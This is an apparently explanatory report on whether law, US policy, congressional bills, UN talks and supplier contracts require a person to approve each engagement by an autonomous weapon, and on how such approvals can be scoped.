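# Human approval of each action by autonomous weapon systems

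## What it means for a person to approve each action

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further action by an operator. This definition is almost word for word from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Lundgren and Wood call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and find essentially the same definition in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars.

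Weapons that fit the definition have existed for decades. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that until now they have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are likely to expand both the range of targets and the places where these weapons are used.

Under per-action approval, an autonomous weapon may find and track targets, but a named person must approve each engagement before it begins. An engagement is one use of force against one target or one defined group of targets. The power to approve it, called engagement authority, belongs to a named commander or a delegate. Law, policy or a contract may require per-action approval. Public debate often confuses it with looser arrangements because they also involve a person somewhere. The quickest way to tell them apart is to look at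 what the weapon does when the person does nothing.

### From finding a target to checking the damage

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A common version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose an armed drone is looking for enemy air defences, and one of them, a radar on the back of a truck, is on a wooded hillside. The drone's sensors pick up the radar's signal (find). Software locates the source (fix) and follows the truck when it moves (track). A person or software then decides whether this object is the right thing to attack, whether the attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force), and which weapon to use (target). The drone strikes (engage). Its camera, or another aircraft's, shows whether the radar is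 still working (assess).

People can make decisions throughout this chain, including before take-off. A commander picks the area, the hours and the types of target, and specialists load the target profile that the software compares with what the sensors detect. Sari notes that most writers on the subject assume that people, not autonomous weapons, define the category of target, and that the weapon then looks for members of it. Once the drone has found the truck, a person can accept or reject it as a candidate. A person can also make or check the positive identification, which in NATO doctrine means reasonable certainty, based on observation, that the object is a valid military objective. A person can then order the strike, call it off while the weapon is on its way (if the weapon allows it), and decide whether to strike again.

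If the enemy radar had been there for weeks, much of this would have happened at a headquarters. Under NATO's procedure for planned targets, staff would list the radar as a candidate, review the law and the intelligence, and place it on a ranked list of approved targets before any unit received it. The crew would still need positive identification before firing. When a target turns up without warning, staff apply the same tests in a shorter, less formal process. "A person approved the target" can therefore describe a decision made long before the strike, by someone who never saw the truck on the hillside. Per-action approval requires a person to approve each strike between the "target" and "engage" steps.

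### The same radar under four arrangements

Under per-action approval, the drone sends the operator its picture of the radar truck and keeps tracking it, but does not strike until the person with engagement authority approves. If that person does not respond because they are busy, unsure, or have lost the radio link, the drone does not strike.

A veto window can look almost identical on the screen to a request for approval. The operator sees the same truck and the same data, but also a countdown, and the strike will go ahead at zero unless the operator stops it. If the countdown lasts thirty seconds, an operator who needs forty to tell whether the vehicle beside the truck is an ambulance has in effect consented to the strike by not stopping it in time.

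In supervised operation, too, the strike goes ahead unless a person intervenes. The drone attacks as soon as its software matches the truck to a target profile, without pausing to announce the engagement, so the person watching has to notice any problem in time to stop the attack.

Under mission approval, a commander approves an area, a period and a type of target at the start, and the weapon then chooses its own engagements. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles in search of enemy radars. According to Sari, operators launch it into a predefined area, where it compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without further confirmation. A commander who sent a Harpy to that hillside would have approved attacks on a type of radar, but not specifically on the radar there. After launch, the weapon will strike unless someone intervenes,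 and with some weapons nobody can.

The default determines which mistakes an overloaded or disconnected crew will make. With per-action approval, a lapse of attention means the target isn't struck, and people on the crew's own side may die if that target was about to fire. Under the other three arrangements, the same lapse allows a strike that nobody checked.

### Phalanx, a gun with two modes

A single weapon can switch between direct human control and automatic operation within seconds. The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft at close range since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, he writes, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that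 is faster than any human crew. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 for the 2023 update. In Sari's account, the automatic mode covers nearly the whole kill chain. The system searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks for a kill with no operator input.

Direct control amounts to approval of each action, as long as the operator has the authority to engage targets. If the operator does nothing, the gun does not fire and the incoming missile keeps flying towards the ship. Once switched to automatic, the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria without further action from the operator. This is supervised operation if someone is watching and can turn the gun off.

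Horowitz counts the operator's decision to switch the gun to automatic mode as human judgment, along with the commander's earlier decision to use the gun to protect the ship. Both are real decisions, and the people who make them can be held accountable. But the operator's decision applies to every object that arrives while automatic mode is on, and the operator doesn't approve firing at each one. The Navy accepts this because a crew facing many missiles at once has too little time to approve each target.

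### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Policy papers and news reports seldom use the names of these four arrangements. They speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the loop being the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike, or they use the categories of the US directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the two vocabularies to each other. The four arrangements fit onto them roughly like this:

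| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Loop phrase | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | No strike | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto window | Strike when the time runs out | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Supervised operation | Strike | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Mission approval | Strike | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

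These categories match approval of each action only loosely, beginning with the first row. A semi-autonomous weapon, in the US sense, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but the definition doesn't limit how long before the strike the operator may select them. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which complete the attack alone after launch. An operator who has the radar truck in view and fires such a missile at it has approved that engagement. Other missiles lock on only after launch, so the operator fires expecting the seeker to find the intended truck. Sari observes that if the search is widened to let the seeker accept any truck of that class, the weapon comes closer to one that selects its own targets.

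Target groups cause a similar problem. The Pentagon gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, a weapon with a human "in the loop" would be searching an area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the original group.

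The middle rows share a label but place different demands on the person. Under the directive, operators can override an operator-supervised weapon, but it needs no further input from them to select and engage targets. This definition covers both a system that announces each strike and waits thirty seconds and one that announces nothing. The directive also classifies operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, although the phrase "on the loop" suggests a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous.

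Other writers do put it halfway. *Warfare* (2026), *Warfare* (2026)

An encyclopedia-style entry equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous" and places Phalanx out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react is much weaker than the machine's. Under the US definitions, Phalanx is operator-supervised when it runs in automatic mode with an operator watching. Sari records a third position, taken by the United Kingdom in 2018, that systems like Phalanx detect targets within parameters the controller has specified but do not both detect and select them by their own reasoning. The same gun has therefore been classed as fully autonomous, supervised and less than autonomous, without any disagreement about how it works.

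Horowitz would drop the loop phrases altogether. He thinks they falsely imply continuous human oversight of each weapon, which even existing guided missiles do not have, and blur a commander's decision to authorise force with an operator's control of a particular shot. He prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard already in the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). His complaint is fair, but his replacement is even broader. In one of his examples, a commander sends a future pilotless aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft launches missiles at them once its software has identified them. He regards this as human judgment with an accountable commander, but the commander approves only the mission and nobody approves the individual shots.

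### Whether a weapon that waits is still autonomous

"Human approval of each action by an autonomous weapon" sounds like a contradiction because many definitions call a weapon autonomous only if it engages targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that cannot fire until someone approves does not meet those definitions while it waits, although the same hardware may be able to engage targets without approval.

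According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can execute an entire mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort. If so, the drone is capable of autonomy, but its design and operating procedure together mean that it is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change to the procedure or the software could remove the need for the operator's approval without changing how the drone looks.

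Definitions based on capability would count such a drone as autonomous even while it waits. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts adopted by consensus a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Nearly 130 countries took part in the agreement, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description, as given in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by their human operator. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft workable and urged states not to narrow it. Lundgren and Wood argue that the adopted wording is far too broad because a weapon built only to destroy objects is "capable of" killing someone with falling debris.

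The text makes an exception, though, when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Several states distrusted this exception. In the debate of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland warned of a loophole, because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. The group's chair later recorded that the exception covers a formation the attackers themselves identified, but not a category within which the system picks its own targets, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

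Per-action approval seems to fit the exception when a person chooses the radar truck and tells the drone to attack it. The fit is less certain when the drone finds the truck and proposes it as a target, and a person quickly approves it. The wording does not settle whether the approver determined the target or the drone did and the approver let it pass.

Lundgren and Wood more usefully judge such a weapon's autonomy function by function along the kill chain. A drone under per-action approval may be autonomous in finding, fixing and tracking the truck but not in engaging it. "Autonomous weapon system" can then describe what the hardware can do, while "per-action approval" or "mission approval" describes how a force is using it. Both facts matter in judging whether a force keeps its rule, but only the first can be inspected on the ground. The Turkish firm STM, for instance, states that a human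 operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes.

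## Whether law, policy or contract requires approval of each action

No treaty in force and no published US policy on conventional weapons requires a person to approve each engagement by an autonomous weapon. Most rules call for human judgment or control but don't specify whether a person must exercise it for every target or may do so once for a whole mission. The firmest commitments concern nuclear weapons. A force can still require approval of each engagement in its rules of engagement, and a supplier can try to impose that requirement through a contract.

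### Duties of the people who plan or decide

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, regulates attacks mainly through Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions.

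Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

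The article does not specify how long before the strike the decision may be made. An artillery officer can approve fire at a point thirty kilometres away based on a scout's report. Whether the officer has met the duty depends on what he or she knew and could have checked at the time. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise says that, when autonomous weapons are used, the duties bind people and the weapon itself does not have to make legal judgments.

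In some circumstances, though, the word "feasible" can amount to a requirement for individual approval. When the United Kingdom and several other states ratified the treaty, they declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Suppose the drone over the wooded hillside has a good link and is sending back a clear picture of the parked radar truck. Looking at the picture before the strike takes a minute, so a commander who lets the drone strike without anyone looking will struggle to show that he or she did everything feasible to verify the target. If the enemy is jamming the link, the same check may not be feasible, and the commander has to rely on what was known before launch or not send the drone.

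Lawyers disagree about how much of this judgment people can exercise in advance. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that the law does not require a person to be involved in each engagement. People would still decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. Software could estimate likely civilian harm, much as military staff already do with standard methods, and people could set in advance how much harm a given type of target would justify. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to weigh military advantage by themselves, so they suggested that people set cautious limits.

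Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic took the opposite view in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They argued that proportionality depends on a reasonable commander's judgment in a particular situation, and that no programmer can foresee every situation. In a 2016 memorandum to diplomats, they asked for human control over individual attacks, not only over whole operations. This appears close to requiring approval of each action, though how close depends on how "attack" is defined.

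### How many engagements fit in one attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It sets no limit on their number, area or duration.

Suppose a commander studies a valley at 9 a.m., finds no civilians, and sends in six drones with permission to destroy any radar of a certain type until 3 p.m. At noon, a family fleeing the fighting stops beside the fourth radar. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander decided on it at 9 a.m., and the question is whether the morning's checks were good enough to cover the next six hours. If each strike is a separate attack, it is hard to name anyone who decided on the fourth.

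State practice gives some support to the wide reading. Lawyers normally assess an air raid on an airfield as one attack, even though it may involve dozens of bombs. The United Kingdom, Germany and Italy, among others, declared on ratification that they would judge military advantage from the attack "considered as a whole", not from isolated parts. An attack that has parts can presumably contain more than one engagement.

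But Article 51 of the treaty limits how broadly an attacker can apply this, because it forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one. A commander could not approve "armoured vehicles" throughout a town and treat everything the weapon found there as a single target. Mines, like autonomous weapons, may strike long after a person has acted, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty reports a general feeling that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person. By that logic, the fourth radar strike would be an attack at noon, regardless of what the commander decided at nine.

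Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, has warned that if lawyers let "an attack" cover ever larger areas and longer periods, people will make fewer and fewer legal judgments, even though the law will still require one for each attack. His worry also applies to Human Rights Watch's formula, because requiring control over "individual attacks" demands little if one attack can last all day.

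The wide reading of "attack" fits the text and past practice better, but only for operations in which the commander's assessment still holds when the last weapon strikes. An assessment may hold for six hours over empty sea but not for twenty minutes in a market town. The law therefore has no general rule that each action must be approved, but in some places a force will find it very hard to comply without such a rule. Anyone drafting one should define the engagement directly and not rely on the legal meaning of "attack".

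### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not specify how many actions a human must approve. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's press release for the 2023 version, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, lists other main requirements. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. None of the listed requirements concerns approval of individual engagements.

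The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz says the omission was intentional because people use the phrase so inconsistently. He uses "human judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable. He also says the US government has consistently opposed the popular phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones.

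In one of Horowitz's examples of what the standard allows, a pilot fires a future air-to-air missile where communications are jammed. After launch, the missile switches on its seeker, uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's authorisation of force and in the pilot's decision to launch. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would meet a far greater variety of situations and would probably need much more oversight and a narrower mission. Human involvement can therefore rise with the difficulty of the setting, but the directive does not state the point at which a person must approve each target.

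According to Just Security, the standard has no formal or agreed definition. It reports that the US mission to the United Nations defended this in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the environment. This flexibility is useful because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a city have different needs. But it also means that an inspector cannot tell from the directive alone whether a crew should have approved a particular strike. The inspector would need the rules of engagement or a commander's orders, which may require approval of each strike even though the directive does not.

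The directive does require senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. *The NDAA*, an analysis of US defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reports that the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the head of research at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second. Horowitz notes that weapons defending bases and ships, such as Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but a law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within thirty days of any waiver.

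These reviews determine whether a type of weapon is fit to use. They cannot replace a decision about whether to attack a particular target. Officials who cite "human approval" under the directive may mean only that the weapon has passed these reviews.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI in national security. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within ninety days and then review it every year. The aims, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, include keeping up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and adopting systems that "respect the chain of command". Any arrangement for using these weapons can respect the chain of command, provided that a commander has chosen it.

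Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week later. Gallego (2026) pointed to the memorandum's call to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether ninety days was enough time to analyze the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would expel American forces.

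His concern about speed had some basis. In a January strategy memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth had written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Still, a revised directive could speed up the review process without changing the standard for human judgment.

The ninety days ended on 3 September 2026. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision, and the January 2023 text is the latest known version. Anyone drafting procedures for American forces should confirm which version applies.

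### The bills before Congress

A directive is an internal order, which the Pentagon can change without a vote. In 2026 several members of Congress tried to put parts of the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

Senator Mark Kelly put forward the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. He also added a provision to the NDAA, and *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described its aim as ensuring that humans keep authority over lethal force. Under the text of Kelly's bill, a commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's situation and to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force. A person could therefore supervise the weapon and be able to stop it without approving each strike.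 Even these powers apply only "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Kelly's bill also provides for weapons that select and engage targets without any human supervision, and no clause requires anyone to approve each engagement. Before the Pentagon could field such a weapon, its director of operational testing would have to certify that the weapon allows "ultimate human responsibility" and works safely and reliably. Independent testers would first have to try to jam and deceive the weapon. The bill would also require regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets manually, so that they could carry on without the autonomous system.

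The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the language mostly to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts of it to Kelly's. The committee's version would require both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the committee's version would also write the Pentagon's review process into law. The military would also have to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

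The committee's text includes a prohibition that would only make the existing standard compulsory. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it as forbidding lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If a commander's approval of a mission counts as an appropriate level of judgment, as Horowitz believes it can, the ban would not apply to a weapon that then chose its own targets.

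The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The bill sets two levels based on the risk to human life or safety if a weapon fails. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk, and level 2 covers those that would pose moderate or high risk. The bill does not state what a person must do at either level, so a crew with a level 2 weapon could not tell from it whether they must approve each shot.

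Other, stricter clauses of the Coons-Reed bill would require staff to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled weapons. A weapon would have to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or obtain further input from an operator. The last option comes close to requiring renewed approval, but only once the weapon has reached the limits of its original permission. The bill would exempt supervised weapons that strike objects to intercept sudden or massed attacks. It would also exempt an unmonitored weapon if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within thirty days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply to exempt weapons.

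The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The new policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This would come close to requiring a named approver for each strike if "use of force" meant a single engagement, but if it meant an operation, one commander could be named for every strike in it. In July, Representative Don Beyer introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), which calls for "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", a phrase that could also apply to either a single engagement or a whole operation.

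Progress in Congress was slow. A motion to move towards debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That month, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the senators' proposals left important gaps in protecting civilians. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

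The latest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The section headings in its first two titles, on procurement and research, include autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels but nothing on human judgment or nuclear launch. That is weak evidence that the Senate committee's provisions are gone, because a general rule on the use of weapons could well be in a later title. It is unclear whether they survived, so the committee's June text is not a reliable guide to the final law.

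### Nuclear weapons

The United States does use the phrase "human in the loop" in its nuclear policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every step critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but accepts it because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and the decision belongs at the highest level.

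This requirement is broader than per-action approval in that it covers actions that inform the decision, such as warning the president of an attack, as well as the decision itself. It is less demanding in that a single presidential order could release many warheads at many targets, and the review does not call for a separate presidential decision on each. As with per-action approval, nothing launches unless a person decides.

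The posture review is policy, and a later administration can replace it. The Senate committee's bill would give part of it the force of law by banning the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so under the bill software could still help choose targets for a strike, although only a person could decide to launch it.

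Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification and did not extend to conventional arms. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the US treasury secretary's account of a new understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that military AI decisions should "involve humans". This understanding covers more weapons than the Lima statement, but it need not mean that a person approves each use, because a commander who approves a mission is also involved.

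### Britain, China, Russia and the Red Cross

The British Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this involvement could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits set before a system operates. British policy therefore does not rule out approving a mission as a whole, although a commander might decide that a particular context requires more human involvement.

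In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, run without human intervention through the entire process, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be banned, so the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off.

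Russia opposes a new binding treaty and argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It accepts that people should keep control of weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on how long and where a weapon may operate, and on the scale of its use, so that a person can exercise judgment and control "in relation to a specific attack". It also asks that people supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

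This would permit a tightly confined mission against objects, such as the radar truck, without individual approval. The ICRC's ban would go much further for strikes on people. No weapon could choose people as targets by itself, so a person would have to choose the target. Of the proposals discussed here, the ban comes closest to legally requiring approval of each action, though only for strikes on people.

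### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The working description they adopted in September 2026 identifies the systems under discussion but does not by itself specify how forces may use them. Their 2026 draft relied on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to address use.

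The phrase is a compromise between "judgement", the American term, and "control", which many other governments prefer. The United States has resisted "control" when it is paired with "meaningful". "Context-appropriate" allows states to agree without settling how much judgement or control they want. A state that favours individual approval could reasonably argue that a crowded city requires it, while another could reasonably argue that a commander's advance limits are enough for a missile battery at sea.

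The group had already moved towards limits of the second kind in its 2023 report, which listed measures that states should take when necessary, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. These measures imply that a weapon may make more than one engagement within the bounds people have set, since such bounds would matter much less if states had meant to require approval of every engagement.

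In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. Governments did not meet that goal, but on 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", reported that experts have two years to draw up a text and that states left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The talks have not yet placed any new legal duty on any force. The language under discussion does not require approval of each action, so a government that wants this requirement in the eventual rules will have to argue for it explicitly.

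### A supplier's attempt to set limits

Private companies can also try to restrict how a military uses their products. The best-known attempt is by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026). Just Security dates the open dispute to February 2026 and describes the weapons at issue as "fully autonomous".

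Even if the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's terms, they would have governed only Claude. The Pentagon could still have put another company's software in a weapon that chooses its own targets, so there would have been no general rule that a person must approve each action. The effect of the terms would also have depended heavily on their definitions. The directive classes a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches as autonomous, but a contract that banned only "fully autonomous" weapons might well allow it. A company that wants a person to approve each strike would have to write that into the contract and define "strike".

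The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld". The government's concern is understandable, since a commander does not want a supplier to be able to change or withhold software during a war. The government did not have to show that Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons were unwise.

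In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which it had lost. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows other suppliers the limits of their leverage. A company can refuse to sell, but a government with other suppliers can buy elsewhere, and a contract clause lasts only as long as the contract. A requirement meant to cover every weapon in a force, whoever built it, has to come from the government, through law, a directive or commanders' orders to their crews.

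## Deciding what one approval covers and who may give it

A commander who requires a person to approve each action has to define what counts as one action. One approval could cover a single shot, a single target, a defined group of targets, or any target of a given type within a set area and period. Broader approvals require fewer decisions, but the approver knows less about each strike.

### Shot, target, group or area

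Air forces already use both narrow and broad approvals. In close air support, meaning air attacks near friendly ground troops, a trained controller clears the aircraft to release weapons. An older edition of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, *JP 3-09.3*, gives controllers two phrases for this. "Cleared hot" allows an aircraft to release weapons at a specific target on that pass only. "Cleared to engage" allows the crew to make several attacks within limits the controller has set, without asking each time.

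Approval of each shot suits slow, deliberate attacks in places with civilians. After the first explosion, people run out of a building or neighbours run towards it to help, so someone should look again before a second bomb falls. It does not work for a gun that fires dozens of rounds a second, and the delay can be dangerous if the first missile misses a target that is about to shoot back.

The approver has to judge whether an object is a lawful target and who else the strike might hurt, so it makes sense to approve each target separately. That judgment usually still holds for a second shot fired moments after the first. Most rules should probably start from one approval per target. The drawback is that ten targets need ten decisions, and some targets may escape or fire before the approver reaches them.

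Group approval works best when the targets are close together, because the approver can check the surroundings of all of them at once. It also lets the weapons strike at the same moment, before any of the targets can drive away from a first explosion. But an approver who only glances at the group may overlook a member that should not be attacked, such as an ambulance in a column of ten vehicles.

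Approval of a target type within an area and a time needs the fewest people and can work without a radio link. It also allows attacks on targets that appear for only a minute or two. US controllers relied on it heavily during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, often giving aircraft "blanket clearance" to attack within a certain area for a set period. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* (2008), the missions that included these attacks struck 15,592 aim points in a month, or 79 per cent of the air attack effort. By 2008 blanket clearance had become very rare, especially in Iraq. An instructor of controllers explained that "you really want control" in a populated area.

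Those aircraft had crews. Under US doctrine, establishing a kill box, an area set aside for such attacks, does not by itself authorize anyone to attack. Aircrew must still identify targets positively and consider civilian harm. An autonomous weapon with the same clearance would have no crew to make these checks.

An approval is a group approval, rather than a mission approval, if the approver could have pointed to every object the weapon was allowed to attack at the time of approval. Approval to attack "these three launchers" is a group approval. Approval to attack "any launcher in the valley until three o'clock" is a mission approval, even if the launchers are called a "target group", because the weapon can add targets that the approver has never seen.

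### Bombs that choose among the vehicles below

Some weapons in service come close to failing this test. The American CBU-105 is a guided bomb that flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, known as skeets. Each skeet finds and attacks an armoured vehicle on its own, using laser and infrared sensors. One bomb can cover an area of about 460 by 150 metres. The person who orders the strike chooses the column of tanks, but nobody chooses which tank each skeet hits. If another armoured vehicle joins the column just before the skeets arrive, they can attack it too.

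US policy treats the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, defends this reading in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. He acknowledges that some people think the Pentagon's directive requires a person to select each target. But he points out that the skeets attack within seconds of release, so approving each one would take forty operators. He also fears that requiring real-time supervision of every weapon would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could harm more civilians.

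Work's example is a good argument against requiring approval of each skeet, but not against having a person who has just looked at the column approve each bomb. A rule can treat the release of one bomb as one engagement and require the approver to consider everything inside the rectangle, including anything that could drive into it before the skeets arrive.

This is tolerable only because the rectangle is small and the wait is short. In the 1990s the United States began developing LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. CNAS reports that leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A rule that allows group approval therefore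 needs numerical limits on area and time.

### The terms of an approval

An approval should identify the specific object as well as its type. For example, it should name "the launcher that drone 4 is tracking at the north end of the orchard" rather than "a launcher", which could mean any launcher that turned up. If the drone loses sight of the launcher and later finds a similar one, nobody can be sure that it is the same vehicle, so the approval should end when the tracking breaks.

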